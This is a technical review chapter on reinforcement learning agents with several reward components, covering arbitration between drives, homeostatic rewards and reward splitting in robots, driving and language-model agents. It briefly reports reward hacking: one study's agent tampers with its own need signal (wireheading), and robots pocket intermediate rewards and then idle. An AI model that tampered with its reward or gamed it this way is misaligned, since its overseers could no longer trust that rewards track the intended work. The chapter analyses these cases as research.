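Training several kinds of agent on each candidate reward would be an obvious remedy, but it would take a lot of computation. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) instead searches for the reward and the learner's settings together, which removes the risk of underrating a good reward because the learner was unsuitable. But it may also fit the reward and the settings more tightly to each other, a drawback if the drive has to keep working after the agent's abilities change.

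## Experiments on acting under several drives at once

An agent with several drives can take only one action at a time, whether an outer loop found those drives or a designer wrote them down. A robot that needs both power and cooling, with a charger to its left and shade to its right, has to go one way first. Researchers have studied this problem with drives they supplied themselves, so their experiments test how well an agent can use several rewards but don't test whether it could have found them.

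### When component values add up

The forager at the junction could add its food and heat values and make the same choice as it would from the external reward. This works for any number of components, on two conditions. Let Qₖ(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of component k when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. If every component uses the same later policy and the same discount factor, then

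Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

where Q is the corresponding value of the external reward. This holds because it makes no difference whether you add up the components at each step and then discount, or discount each component and then add.

Fatemi and Tavakoli require all the components in their algorithms to share one discount factor, because an agent that discounts them differently can misjudge an action. Suppose an action brings rewards of +10 and −8 together on the third step. The total is 2, so the action can't be worth more than 2 at any single discount factor. But if the agent discounts the first component at 0.9 and the second at 0.5, it values the action at 8.1 − 2.0 = 6.1, which is far too high.

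The condition about the policy causes more trouble, because ordinary Q-learning breaks it. After each step, Q-learning moves a component's estimate towards

rₖ + γ · (the highest value of Qₖ among the next actions)

which is right if the agent's next action is the best one for component k. With several components, it often isn't. Sarsa, a later alternative, moves the estimate towards

rₖ + γ · (the value of Qₖ for the action the agent actually takes next)

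so every component evaluates the policy that the whole agent follows.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward and its own learning process. The subagents send their values for every action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The agent learns the best policy for the total reward if the subagents use Sarsa, but generally not if they use Q-learning.

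Russell and Zimdars also prefer this design to one in which subagents only recommend actions. Suppose one drive values three actions at 10, 0 and 8, and another values them at 0, 10 and 8. Each drive would recommend an action that the other values at 0. An agent that adds the values gets 10, 10 and 16, so it chooses the third action as a compromise.

### Three fruits and an agent that never moves

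With Q-learning, the agent can fail completely. Suppose a forager stands where three dead-end passages meet, each one step long with a fruit worth 1 at the end. The fourth direction is a wall, and walking into it wastes a step. Each fruit has its own component, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

If the forager takes a fruit, it earns 1 at once. Each of the other fruits is then two steps away, so its component is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and the sum is

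1 + 2(0.81) = 2.62

If the forager walks into the wall, each fruit is still one step away. Each component's estimate assumes that the forager will go straight to that fruit next, so each is worth 0.9, and the sum is

3(0.9) = 2.70

The forager therefore walks into the wall. Nothing has changed, so it does the same on every later step and never eats. Further practice doesn't correct the mistake, because each estimate is already accurate for an agent that heads straight for that fruit, and the mistake is adding three estimates that can't all come true.

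Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar example and call such a state an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. A slightly bigger meal would break the donkey's tie, but the forager would still wait if one fruit were worth 1.1, because waiting would score 2.79 and taking that fruit 2.72.

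They call a component with its own learner an advisor, and they compare three assumptions about how later moves will be chosen, any of which an advisor can use in its estimates. An egocentric advisor assumes that its own preferences will decide the moves, an agnostic advisor assumes that they will be random, and an empathic advisor assumes that the whole agent will choose them. The table shows all three applied to the forager.

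| Type of advisor | Take a fruit | Walk into the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| Agnostic | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Empathic | 2.47 | 2.22 |

The empathic figures are correct. The forager can eat its fruits on the first, third and fifth steps, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47, and wasting a step first multiplies that total by 0.9. The agnostic figures are too low, but they rank the two actions correctly. They also add up correctly, because they all use the same random policy.

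Another remedy is to keep egocentric advisors and lower the discount factor, γ. In the three-fruit example, waiting scores higher only when γ is above 0.5. For tasks where the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is 1/3. They also prove that attractors can't occur if, for every advisor, no action is worse than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, because work on one job leaves the others where they were. Navigation tasks rarely do, because moving towards one goal usually means moving away from another.

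### Testing the remedies in a maze

Laroche and colleagues tried these options in Pac-Boy, a simplified maze game with 76 positions and two ghosts that move at random. At the start of each game, every position except the player's had a 50% chance of holding a fruit. The reward was 1 for eating a fruit and -10 for running into a ghost. Each possible fruit location had its own advisor, which received as input only the player's position and whether its fruit was still there.

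With egocentric advisors and γ at 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghosts perfectly but scored barely better than a simple linear learner. With γ at 0.4, the same advisors played almost optimally, because heading for the nearest fruit is a good plan in this maze. Empathic advisors with γ at 0.9 did about as well but took longer to finish. Agnostic advisors rarely cleared the maze. Their estimates made even distant ghosts look dangerous, because a player moving at random near a ghost will probably be caught.

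The low discount factor has a drawback that doesn't appear in the basic game. At γ = 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth only 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003, compared with 0.39 at γ = 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the advisors with the low discount factor could no longer detect distant fruits. Empathic advisors did better even when their noise had 100 times the variance.

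Laroche and colleagues' proof that empathic advisors lead to the best overall policy assumes that each advisor sees the full state. In Pac-Boy, an advisor that sees one fruit has to guess what the whole agent will do, because the agent's actions also depend on fruits the advisor can't see. The method always converged in their experiments, but they had no proof that it always would. An agent therefore gives up some of the guarantee if each of its drives attends only to what concerns it, and that narrow focus is much of the appeal of separate drives.

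Egocentric values can be easier to learn than optimal ones. In another experiment, Laroche and colleagues calculated both kinds of value for a five-by-five grid with five fruits, and trained the same kind of network to predict them from 1,000 examples. If the networks had learned both perfectly, the optimal values would have produced better behaviour than the summed egocentric values. But the networks learned the egocentric values more accurately, and so behaved better with them. They did so because an egocentric value depends only on the distance to each fruit, whereas the optimal value depends on the best order in which to visit them all.

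Predicting a separate value for each fruit made learning faster still, but the network achieved much of the improvement by predicting only the egocentric total. An agent can therefore benefit from an easier prediction target without keeping its drives separate.

### The Hybrid Reward Architecture in *Ms. Pac-Man*

The best-known success of separate values is the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), from Microsoft's Maluuba laboratory. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) gave one network several outputs, or heads, each of which learns the value of one reward component. The agent adds up the heads' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

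The first test of HRA used a ten-by-ten grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each game. HRA had a head for each location. The comparison agent, a deep Q-network, used an identical network but learned from the total reward. HRA learned clearly better. Its best version was agnostic, meaning that its heads estimated values for a player that moves at random.

This is a clean comparison of architectures, but the two agents didn't receive the same information. HRA's training signal identified which fruit the agent had eaten, while the other agent received only a reward of 1. Vamplew and colleagues expect a vector reward to provide this advantage, but an agent that had to find the reward's components for itself wouldn't start with it.

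HRA also improved when van Seijen and colleagues gave it a further hint by removing irrelevant inputs, so that each head received only the player's position and its own fruit. The deep Q-network got worse when they gave it the same reduced network. It estimates a single total that depends on every fruit, so none of its inputs are irrelevant.

In the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player eats pellets and fruit in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. The table compares HRA's final scores with those of human players, the best earlier programs, and A3C, a standard learning algorithm that the researchers also trained. The game begins the same way each time with a fixed start, and at different points taken from a human player's game with random starts.

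| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, from screen pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, with objects separated | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA needed about 150 million frames of play, while A3C had 800 million, but the researchers gave HRA a lot of help. Their software picked out each object's position from the screen. They gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. They also had the agent learn how to reach each location in each maze, which took nearly 1,800 value functions. To value a pellet, HRA looked up the value of reaching its location and multiplied it by the pellet's points.

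The last row of the table shows that separating the objects on the screen made little difference to A3C. That rules out one explanation of HRA's success. It doesn't show how much came from splitting the reward and how much from the location values, because A3C had neither. (Another version of HRA reached 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display, but it did so by recording successful sequences of moves and replaying them.)

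Arbitration also had to be tuned by hand. An early version of HRA reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. It had trouble finishing levels because the penalty for ghosts outweighed the reward for the last few pellets. A pellet was worth 10 and a ghost −1,000, so a value of 0.01 for reaching a ghost's location was enough to cancel a full-value pellet. The problem grew as the agent learned more about the routes to the ghosts. Van Seijen and colleagues solved it by reducing the ghost multiplier to −10 and rescaling the combined value of everything that earned points to between 0 and 1, so that the last pellet attracted the agent as strongly as a full screen of pellets had.

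That change is sensible, but it meant the agent no longer acted on the sum of its components. People had adjusted the balance between food and fear until the agent played well.

The agents in the earlier score-splitting experiments avoided part of this problem. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* explains, in its comparison with HRA, that *RD2*, which learned to split an Atari score into two components, updated each component using the next action with the highest summed value. The components therefore evaluated the same policy. They also shared the score's scale, because they had to add up to it.

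### Drives on different scales

Drives from separate sources have no common scale. Hunger might depend on grams of sugar and cold on degrees, and those units don't determine how many grams should offset one degree.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, studied acting under several drives at once with a simulated rabbit on a five-by-five grid. One module earns 1 for eating and −0.1 on every other step. Another earns −1 for meeting a wolf and 0.1 on every other step. Splitting the problem reduces the number of arrangements each module must consider from 25³ = 15,625 (rabbit, food and wolf) to 25² = 625 (rabbit and either food or wolf).

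Suppose the food module gives going north a value 0.5 higher than going south, while the wolf module gives going south a value 0.2 higher than going north. An agent that adds the values goes north. If the wolf module's rewards were ten times as large, the agent would go south, even though the wolf would be no more dangerous and the module on its own would behave as before.

Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf rewards by 10 to simulate modules written by different authors. The agent that summed the modules' Sarsa values then scored clearly lower. Sarsa makes the modules evaluate the same policy, but it doesn't put their values in the same units.

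No arbitration rule avoids every problem of this sort. In an earlier paper, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas treated the modules as voters and showed that the problem reduces to Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about elections. With three or more actions, no rule can meet five reasonable conditions at once: work for any set of modules, follow them when they all agree, ignore other options when comparing two actions, give the same result when a module's rewards change scale, and never let one module decide everything. Adding the modules' values, for instance, can give a different result when one module's rewards change scale.

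Simpkins and Isbell accept a dictator, an arbitrator called Arbi-Q that is itself a learning agent and whose actions are choices of which module takes control. Arbi-Q has its own reward of 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when the rabbit meets the wolf, and 0.5 on any other step. It learned to let the wolf module decide when the wolf was near and the food module decide otherwise. Multiplying the wolf rewards by 10 made no difference to its score.

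The researchers compared the two methods using the same score that served as the arbitrator's reward. This favoured Arbi-Q in principle, but the advantage was probably small, because the methods scored about the same when the modules had matching scales. A bigger limitation is that the arbitrator picks one module at a time, so it can't find the compromise that was worth 8 to both drives, because neither module would choose it.

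Arbi-Q also brings back a single reward for the whole agent, which makes it a plausible design for an agent that starts with one external reward. That reward could train the arbitrator while internal rewards trained the modules. The internal rewards wouldn't have to add up to the external reward or even share a scale. But the agent would still need a way to obtain its modules, and its designer would still have to express the overall trade-off as one number.

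### Drives as distances from a set point

Hunger and thirst differ from fruit and ghosts in a further way, because their importance changes with the state of the body. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a reward with this property in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Each internal variable, such as water or blood sugar, has a level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, which is its ideal level. A drive function measures how far the body as a whole is from its ideal state:

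D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward at each step is the amount by which D falls:

r = D(before the step) − D(after the step)

When n and m are both 2, D is straight-line distance. A meal brings a reward if it moves the agent closer to its set points, and a penalty if the agent has already eaten enough.

An agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal state, provided γ is below 1. To see why, add up the discounted rewards on a path that ends at the set points. Most of the terms combine, which leaves

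total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)·(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Since the agent can't change its starting drive D₀, it earns the most reward by keeping the later drives small. If γ were 1, the second term would disappear, and the agent would earn as much from a slow recovery as from a quick one.

Such an agent can act on needs it expects as well as those it has now. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulation in which a bell regularly came before a spell of cold. The agent learned to shiver at the bell, which briefly moved its temperature away from the set point but reduced the total deviation. They also point out that an agent may have to let one variable get worse to restore another, as when the body runs a fever to fight an infection. Both behaviours follow from one drive function and one reward number, so they aren't evidence that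 the agent has separate drives.

### Four learners against one

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether separate learners handle needs of this kind better. The test environment was a small grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different region. Each resource raised one of four internal variables, which started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. An agent that stayed at one resource would top up one variable while the other three declined.

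One agent had a single deep Q-network and one reward, the fall in the overall drive D. The other had a separate network for each of the four internal variables, with a reward that depended on that variable alone. It added the four networks' values for each action and took the action with the highest sum. Both agents saw the same surroundings and all four internal levels, and each had a total of about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Each learned during one continuous life of 30,000 steps.

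A Q-learning agent normally explores its environment by acting at random for some time. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better with more random exploration, but the modular agent hardly needed any. With only one random step, it matched or outperformed the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's behavior provides exploration for the others. When the hunger module leads the agent to food, for example, the thirst module also learns from places that its own choices would not have led to.

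A second test fixed the fourth variable at 20, a level neither agent had encountered, halfway through each agent's life. The modular agent kept the other three variables near their set points. The single learner's control of them deteriorated and didn't clearly recover.

These results, which come from 50 trained copies of each agent in the second test, look like good evidence for keeping drives separate. But the two agents were optimising different totals. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2. If two variables are 3 and 4 units from their set points, the single learner's drive is

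√(3⁴ + 4⁴) = √337 ≈ 18.4

while the modules' drives are √3⁴ = 9 and √4⁴ = 16, which add up to 25. The difference affects what each agent has reason to do. The table shows the reward for reducing one of these deviations by one unit while the other stays the same.

| Change | Single learner | Sum over the modules |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3 | 5.6 | 7 |
| From 3 to 2 | 1.9 | 5 |

The single learner gets about three times as much reward for dealing with the larger deviation as for the smaller one, and the modular agent gets 1.4 times as much. In the single learner's formula, a severe need makes other needs count for less. Yoshida and colleagues regard this as a strength of the approach, because animals' needs show such competition. The modules' rewards don't have this effect.

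This matters a great deal in the second test. A variable fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set point, and it contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. Suppose another variable is one unit from its set point and the remaining two are at theirs. Before the change, with the fourth variable also at its set point, correcting that deviation would have earned the single learner a reward of 1. Afterwards, it earns

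√50,626 − √50,625 ≈ 0.002

The module for that variable still receives a reward of 1. Dulberg and colleagues note that the fixed variable no longer provides any reward, but under the single learner's formula it also removes nearly all the reward for maintaining the other three. The single learner's poor recovery may therefore come from the formula more than from having one network. A fairer control would be a single network that receives the sum of the four modules' rewards, because it would face the same unfamiliar input but keep its incentive to maintain the other variables.

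The exploration result seems more robust. All four deviations were equal at the start, so both formulas gave the agents the same relative incentives when exploration mattered most.

The discount factor also helped the modular agent. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the single learner. Summed Q-learning is fairly safe at that value. In the three-fruit example, it would score taking a fruit and waiting equally, at 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the modular agent might have got stuck between its resources, as Pac-Boy did in the middle of its maze.

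A later, longer article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the advantages of a modular design may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. Hamidi and Deacon cite both papers as evidence that agents with several competing selves outperform agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. The 2022 experiment only partly supports this, because the reward formula changed along with the architecture.

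### Needs in continuous time, and needs an agent can fake

Other researchers have kept a single drive function and made the agent's body more realistic. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent that uses up its resources even when it does nothing. It needs two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and also suffers from muscle fatigue and lack of sleep. It can walk, run, eat or rest. The researchers criticise an earlier model by Konidaris and Barto for telling the agent which drive to prioritise at each moment. Their own agent learned when to attend to each need and how to keep its internal state in balance. The experimenters still chose the needs, the set points and the formula that combined them, so the agent learned when to act on drives it already had.

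*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests whether a set point makes a drive safer than an ordinary reward. It might, because a satisfied need offers nothing more to gain. The agent in the study can tamper with its own need signal. Satisfying a reward signal directly, without doing what it was meant to encourage, is known as wireheading. The paper proves that the total homeostatic reward has an upper limit and reports an experiment on PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

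Under this reward, the best policy would tamper once or twice per episode and still complete the task, but PPO wireheaded and never learned the task. The limit removed most of the long-run incentive to tamper, but it didn't make the task as easy to discover as tampering.

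## Reward splitting in language models, robots and driving

The Atari agents had to work out the parts of their score from the screen and the points. Language models offer another source of information, because their training text describes what matters when people run an experiment, pack a lunch or deliver a parcel. In several systems from 2025 and 2026, developers use this knowledge, or their own, to divide a score or add parts to it. This supplies information that a total score lacks, but it also means the agent usually hasn't found the categories itself.

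### One reward for a whole attempt

A language-model agent may take dozens of turns on a task and receive one reward at the end. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. If three attempts earn 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the advantages are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first two attempts more likely and every token in the third less likely.

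Terzolo and colleagues, who work at the freelancing company Upwork, object to treating all the tokens alike. They describe two attempts at a science experiment that both earn 0.4. In one, the agent fails to collect everything it needs, and in the other it collects the right things but misreads the result. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage, so if 0.4 is below average, it discourages the good collecting in the second attempt along with the bad reasoning.

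Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks (RLDS) starts from a fixed list of subtasks that engineers write for each kind of task, with weights that sum to one. For ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science experiments, the list has six entries, including identifying objects (weight 0.20), scientific reasoning (0.15) and efficient exploration (0.10). After each attempt, the language model that made it reads the record, grades each subtask from 1 to 5, and identifies the turn that decided how the subtask went. The model also writes a reflection on some of the worst attempts and retries them from an earlier turn, and these retries join the group of attempts.

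The grades then divide the attempt's reward R:

share of subtask k = R · (gₖ − 1) / (the sum of g − 1 over all subtasks)

where gₖ is the grade for subtask k. A grade of 1 counts as failure and earns no share. (If every grade is 1, the shares are equal.) The program subtracts the group's average share for each subtask, which gives a separate advantage for each. The table applies this to the two science attempts, with two subtasks and no other attempts in the group.

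| Attempt | Grades (collecting, reasoning) | Shares | Subtask advantages | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor collecting | 2, 4 | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.1, +0.1 | 0 |
| Poor reasoning | 4, 2 | 0.3, 0.1 | +0.1, −0.1 | 0 |

Finally, the program multiplies each subtask's advantage by its weight and concentrates the result on the tokens around the deciding turn, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one turn. In the second attempt, tokens from the collecting phase become more likely and tokens from the reasoning phase become less likely, whereas GRPO would have gotten no training signal from this pair of attempts.

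### What an exact sum does not guarantee

The shares always add up to the reward. Terzolo and colleagues call this a safeguard because a model that grades itself can move reward between subtasks but can't create any. The safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the weights are applied after the reward is split. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, planning a path has a weight of 0.35 and avoiding the edges has a weight of 0.10. Before the comparison with the group, a successful attempt counts for 0.35 if the grades credit only planning, and for 0.10 if they credit only avoiding the edges.

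A fixed total also means that raising one subtask's share lowers another's. Suppose two science attempts both earn 1 and both get a grade of 5 for collecting, but the first gets 5 for reasoning and the second gets 3. Collecting's share is 0.5 in the first attempt and 0.67 in the second. The average is 0.58, so the first attempt gets a negative advantage for collecting, although its collecting was just as good.

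When the reward is 0, every share is 0, whatever the grades. FrozenLake gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so an agent that planned a good path and then slipped gets no credit for the planning. The grading can only change which turns get most of the blame. The example of the two science attempts depends on a simulator that gives partial credit.

### Where the subtasks helped

Terzolo and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on ScienceWorld, FrozenLake and two other tasks. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and in DeepResearch, it writes long answers with citations. RLDS's best validation score was higher than GRPO's by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld (95% interval 9.8 to 13.3) and by 9.8 points on FrozenLake (7.0 to 12.8). On HotpotQA and DeepResearch, the differences were within the noise. The table gives the gains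 as percentages of the GRPO score.

| Task | Turn limit | Relative gain | Change in time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 26.7% ± 4.8 | −10.9% |
| FrozenLake | 10 | 11.7% ± 3.8 | +139.0% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 1.9% ± 5.1 | +125.9% |
| DeepResearch | 10 | 0.7% ± 1.7 | +64.0% |

Their explanation is that the method helps when an agent does well on some subtasks and badly on others within the same attempt, and when the turns that decide each subtask are far apart. In ScienceWorld, the deciding turn was about turn 2 for breaking down the goal and about turns 11 to 13 for reasoning and keeping track of objects. The subtask advantages there kept having opposite signs during training. On HotpotQA and DeepResearch they mostly moved together, which leaves little for a split to recover.

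This fits all four results, but four tasks can't establish it, especially since they also differ in length and in how they give rewards. The intervals come from resampling the test questions for a trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. RLDS also includes retries and extra training on the successful ones, which plain GRPO lacks. Terzolo and colleagues ran a version with reflections, retries and ordinary advantages, but the headline gains are measured against GRPO. On the three shorter tasks, those gains also don't account for the extra computing time.

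Writing the list of subtasks took several attempts for each task. Terzolo and colleagues recommend subtasks that follow one another in time, such as planning a search, extracting evidence and grounding the answer. They advise against general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use", because the grader tends to pick the same deciding turn for all of them, and the method then behaves much like GRPO. So much of the benefit probably comes from assigning feedback to the right turn, which is closer to splitting a reward over time than to splitting it among separate concerns.

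DeepResearch's reward was already a weighted sum, with 0.7 for a rubric and 0.1 each for citations, format and searching. The engineers added these up and had the model divide the total among five skills. Citations appear in both lists, so the engineers could have checked the concerns themselves by comparing the model's share for citations with the points the agent earned for them.

### Eight channels in a driving system

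A split can also leave the agent's goal unchanged. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a driving policy that learns in simulated traffic built from real driving logs. Its external reward has penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, a bonus of 0.5 for reaching a goal point, and a term for driving quality. The quality term multiplies six scores between 0 and 1, for lane crossing, the centreline, the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the scores are multiplied, a very smooth ride can't make up for a dangerously short time to collision.

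The critic, a network that estimates future reward during training, has eight outputs, or channels. One predicts the penalties, one the goal bonus, and the other six the driving-quality reward. The engineers chose these categories. They also needed a rule for dividing the driving-quality reward, because it is a product of six scores and a product has no natural division into a sum. Under their rule, each score's share is proportional to how far it falls short of 1, and if all six scores are 1, the shares are equal.

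Suppose comfort scores 0.5, time to collision scores 0.8 and the other four channels score 1. The reward is the product of the scores, 0.4, leaving out a constant factor. The shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.2, so the comfort channel gets 5/7 of the reward, or 0.29, the time-to-collision channel gets 0.11, and the other four get nothing. After a perfect ride, each channel would get 1/6, or 0.17. The comfort channel therefore gets more reward from this jerky ride than from a perfect one. An agent that pursued that channel alone would do best by keeping the ride very slightly uncomfortable.

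This does no harm to the car, because its policy learns only from the sum. The channels share a discount factor and a policy, so their values add up correctly. The engineers use the channels to give the critic more structured targets and to diagnose the system. This is the safest use of a split in this group, although anyone who took a high comfort value to mean a comfortable ride could get the diagnosis backwards.

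The policy averaged 93.01 out of 100 across six settings of the driving benchmark nuPlan and beat a replay of the recorded human drives in all six. That score reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't measure what the eight channels contribute.

Splitting a reward can't produce a channel for something the reward leaves out. The reward in those runs included nothing about traffic lights, so no channel did either. When the engineers added a term for red lights in separate runs, the rate of violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six benchmark scores also fell, because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations.

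### Rewards for finishing part of a task

Robots that follow spoken or written commands have the same problem as the science agent, and it is often worse. A robot told to pack a lunch may earn a reward only if it completes the whole job. *STRUCTRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) keeps this final reward and adds smaller ones for subtasks. Because the new rewards are added to the original, this isn't strictly a decomposition.

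A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the command and some rules about format, and returns an ordered list of subtasks. For the lunch, the robot must open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and then close the box. A fixed procedure turns each subtask into a test of the simulator's state, such as whether the apple is inside the box. The robot earns a subtask's reward once, and only after it has finished everything that must come before. The amount depends on speed:

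subtask reward = 0.6 / (1 + T / T_d)

where T is the time since the previous rewarded subtask and T_d is the average time in human demonstrations. A robot that matches the demonstrations earns 0.3, and one that takes twice as long earns 0.2. Completing the whole task earns 2.

Yin and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated kitchen tasks with GR00T-N1.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. With only the final reward, the robot succeeded in 41.3% of trials. Fixed rewards for subtasks raised this to 47.4%, and adding the rules about speed and order raised it to 49.2%. The language model supplied the categories from its general knowledge, the engineers supplied the tests, and the demonstrations supplied the timings. Both the list of subtasks and the timings affected success. With subtasks from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate was 45.7%, compared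 with 49.1% in the matching run. When Yin and colleagues replaced the demonstration times with equal slices of the time limit, the success rate dropped to 43.1%.

The researchers also varied how finely the language model divided the tasks. In the finest version, the robot earned rewards for small movements, such as bringing its gripper a little closer to an object.

| Average number of subtask rewards per task | Success rate |
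|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1 | 45.9% |
| About 2.5 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 14 | 44.1% |
| 29 | 43.6% |
| 52 | 37.6% |

Dividing a task more finely makes rewards arrive earlier, often before the robot has achieved anything useful, and increases the total reward for partial progress. Yin and colleagues tested these effects separately. To test timing, they kept the same 80 subtasks (an average of five per task) and their order, but moved 78 of the rewards to an earlier point in the same movement. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. To test the total, they kept all 224 subtasks of the version with 14 per task, but capped the reward a robot could collect from them in one trial. Success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, more than half of the way back to the peak.

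The effect of the total is plausible because the subtask rewards can add up to more than the 2 for finishing the job. At the demonstrators' pace, 5 subtasks are worth only 1.5, but 14 are worth 4.2 and 52 are worth 15.6. The potential-based hints in the predator experiment cancelled out over an episode, but these rewards don't, so they can change which behavior earns the robot the most reward. In some trials, robots collected the intermediate rewards and then stood idle until time ran out.

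These controls are careful, but each result averages three evaluations of a trained robot, not three separate training runs. They also show that more parts aren't always better, since the best number depended on how much reward each part carried. An agent that split its own reward would have to decide how many parts to use.

### A search that can rewrite its categories

Earlier searches for internal rewards either used drives that people had named in advance or produced a single unnamed number. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) let an outer loop revise the names as well. GPT-5, a model that can process images and text, divides an instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards as code. Each candidate is a weighted sum with one part per subtask. The program trains a simulated robot on each candidate. GPT-5 then reviews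 recordings of the robots, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. It uses these notes to rewrite the subtasks and the code, but the number of subtasks stays the same. The cycle runs five times.

In one test, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The robot pushed the package when trained with the new method, but threw it to the target when trained with a reward from Eureka, an earlier method that revises its reward code using only numerical results. The two methods succeeded about equally often over four humanoid tasks, but GPT-4.1, another language model, judged from videos that the new one followed the instructions more closely. Human judges would be a better check, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company and may overlook the same things.

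The example suits the question of matching a designer's wishes, because "the package reached the target" is true whether the package was pushed or thrown. But Lee and colleagues' system gets those wishes from the instruction rather than recovering them from a score.

### Reading the parts from the code

The easiest case is a reward whose code is available. *TalkToAgent* uses GPT-4.1 to explain the behaviour of agents that have already finished training. In the test system, an agent controls two pumps to keep water in two tanks at target levels. Its reward is

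r = −[100·(error in tank 1)² + 100·(error in tank 2)² + (change in pump settings)²]

with all quantities rescaled. If the errors are 0.1 and 0.2 and the pump settings change by 0.3, the reward is −(1 + 4 + 0.09) = −5.09. From the code for this formula, the language model writes a new function that returns the three named parts separately. A simulation then estimates when each part will arrive. When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve at one moment, the system answered that it was mainly correcting the level in tank 2, at some cost in pumping effort.

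The engineer who wrote the formula supplied these categories, and the agent never learns from the parts. The paper reports that GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5% of questions when its prompt included examples, but it doesn't report how often the model divided a reward correctly. A program could easily check that the parts add up to the original reward, but that wouldn't show whether they were named correctly. A reward from a trained network also has no separate terms to read.

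### Several dimensions from one preference label

Developers often train a language model on human preferences. A person marks which of two answers is better, but the label doesn't include a reason. A reward model trained on many such labels gives each answer a single score.

Decomposed reward models, a method from 2025, try to recover several dimensions from the same labels. A language model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. For every pair of answers, the method subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the direction in which these differences are largest, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. Each direction becomes a reward component. Nobody has to supply a list of categories, so this method is the closest of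 these to what the Atari agents attempted.

The technique chooses directions by how much the paired answers differ along them, so a direction can mix separate concerns. Suppose the lists contain just two numbers, politeness and accuracy. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer is better by 1 on both. In the other half, it is better by 1 on politeness alone. Measured from zero, the direction with the largest differences is 0.85 politeness plus 0.53 accuracy, and the direction at right angles to it is 0.85 accuracy minus 0.53 politeness. Both are mixtures, like the forager's "food minus burns", so a designer couldn't adjust one concern without changing the other. Real lists have thousands of entries, and the largest differences between answers may not be the ones that people care about most.

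Experimenters can compare the directions with human categories by using pairs of answers that people have already sorted. A direction is a reasonable candidate for a safety component if it ranks the safe answer higher when the two answers differ only in safety, and does no better than chance when they differ only in humour. With many directions, though, some will match by luck. Among 100 directions that ranked answers at random, the best would typically get about 34 out of 50 safety pairs right (68%). For a convincing check, experimenters would therefore choose the direction using one set of pairs and test it on another.

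## Evidence from animals

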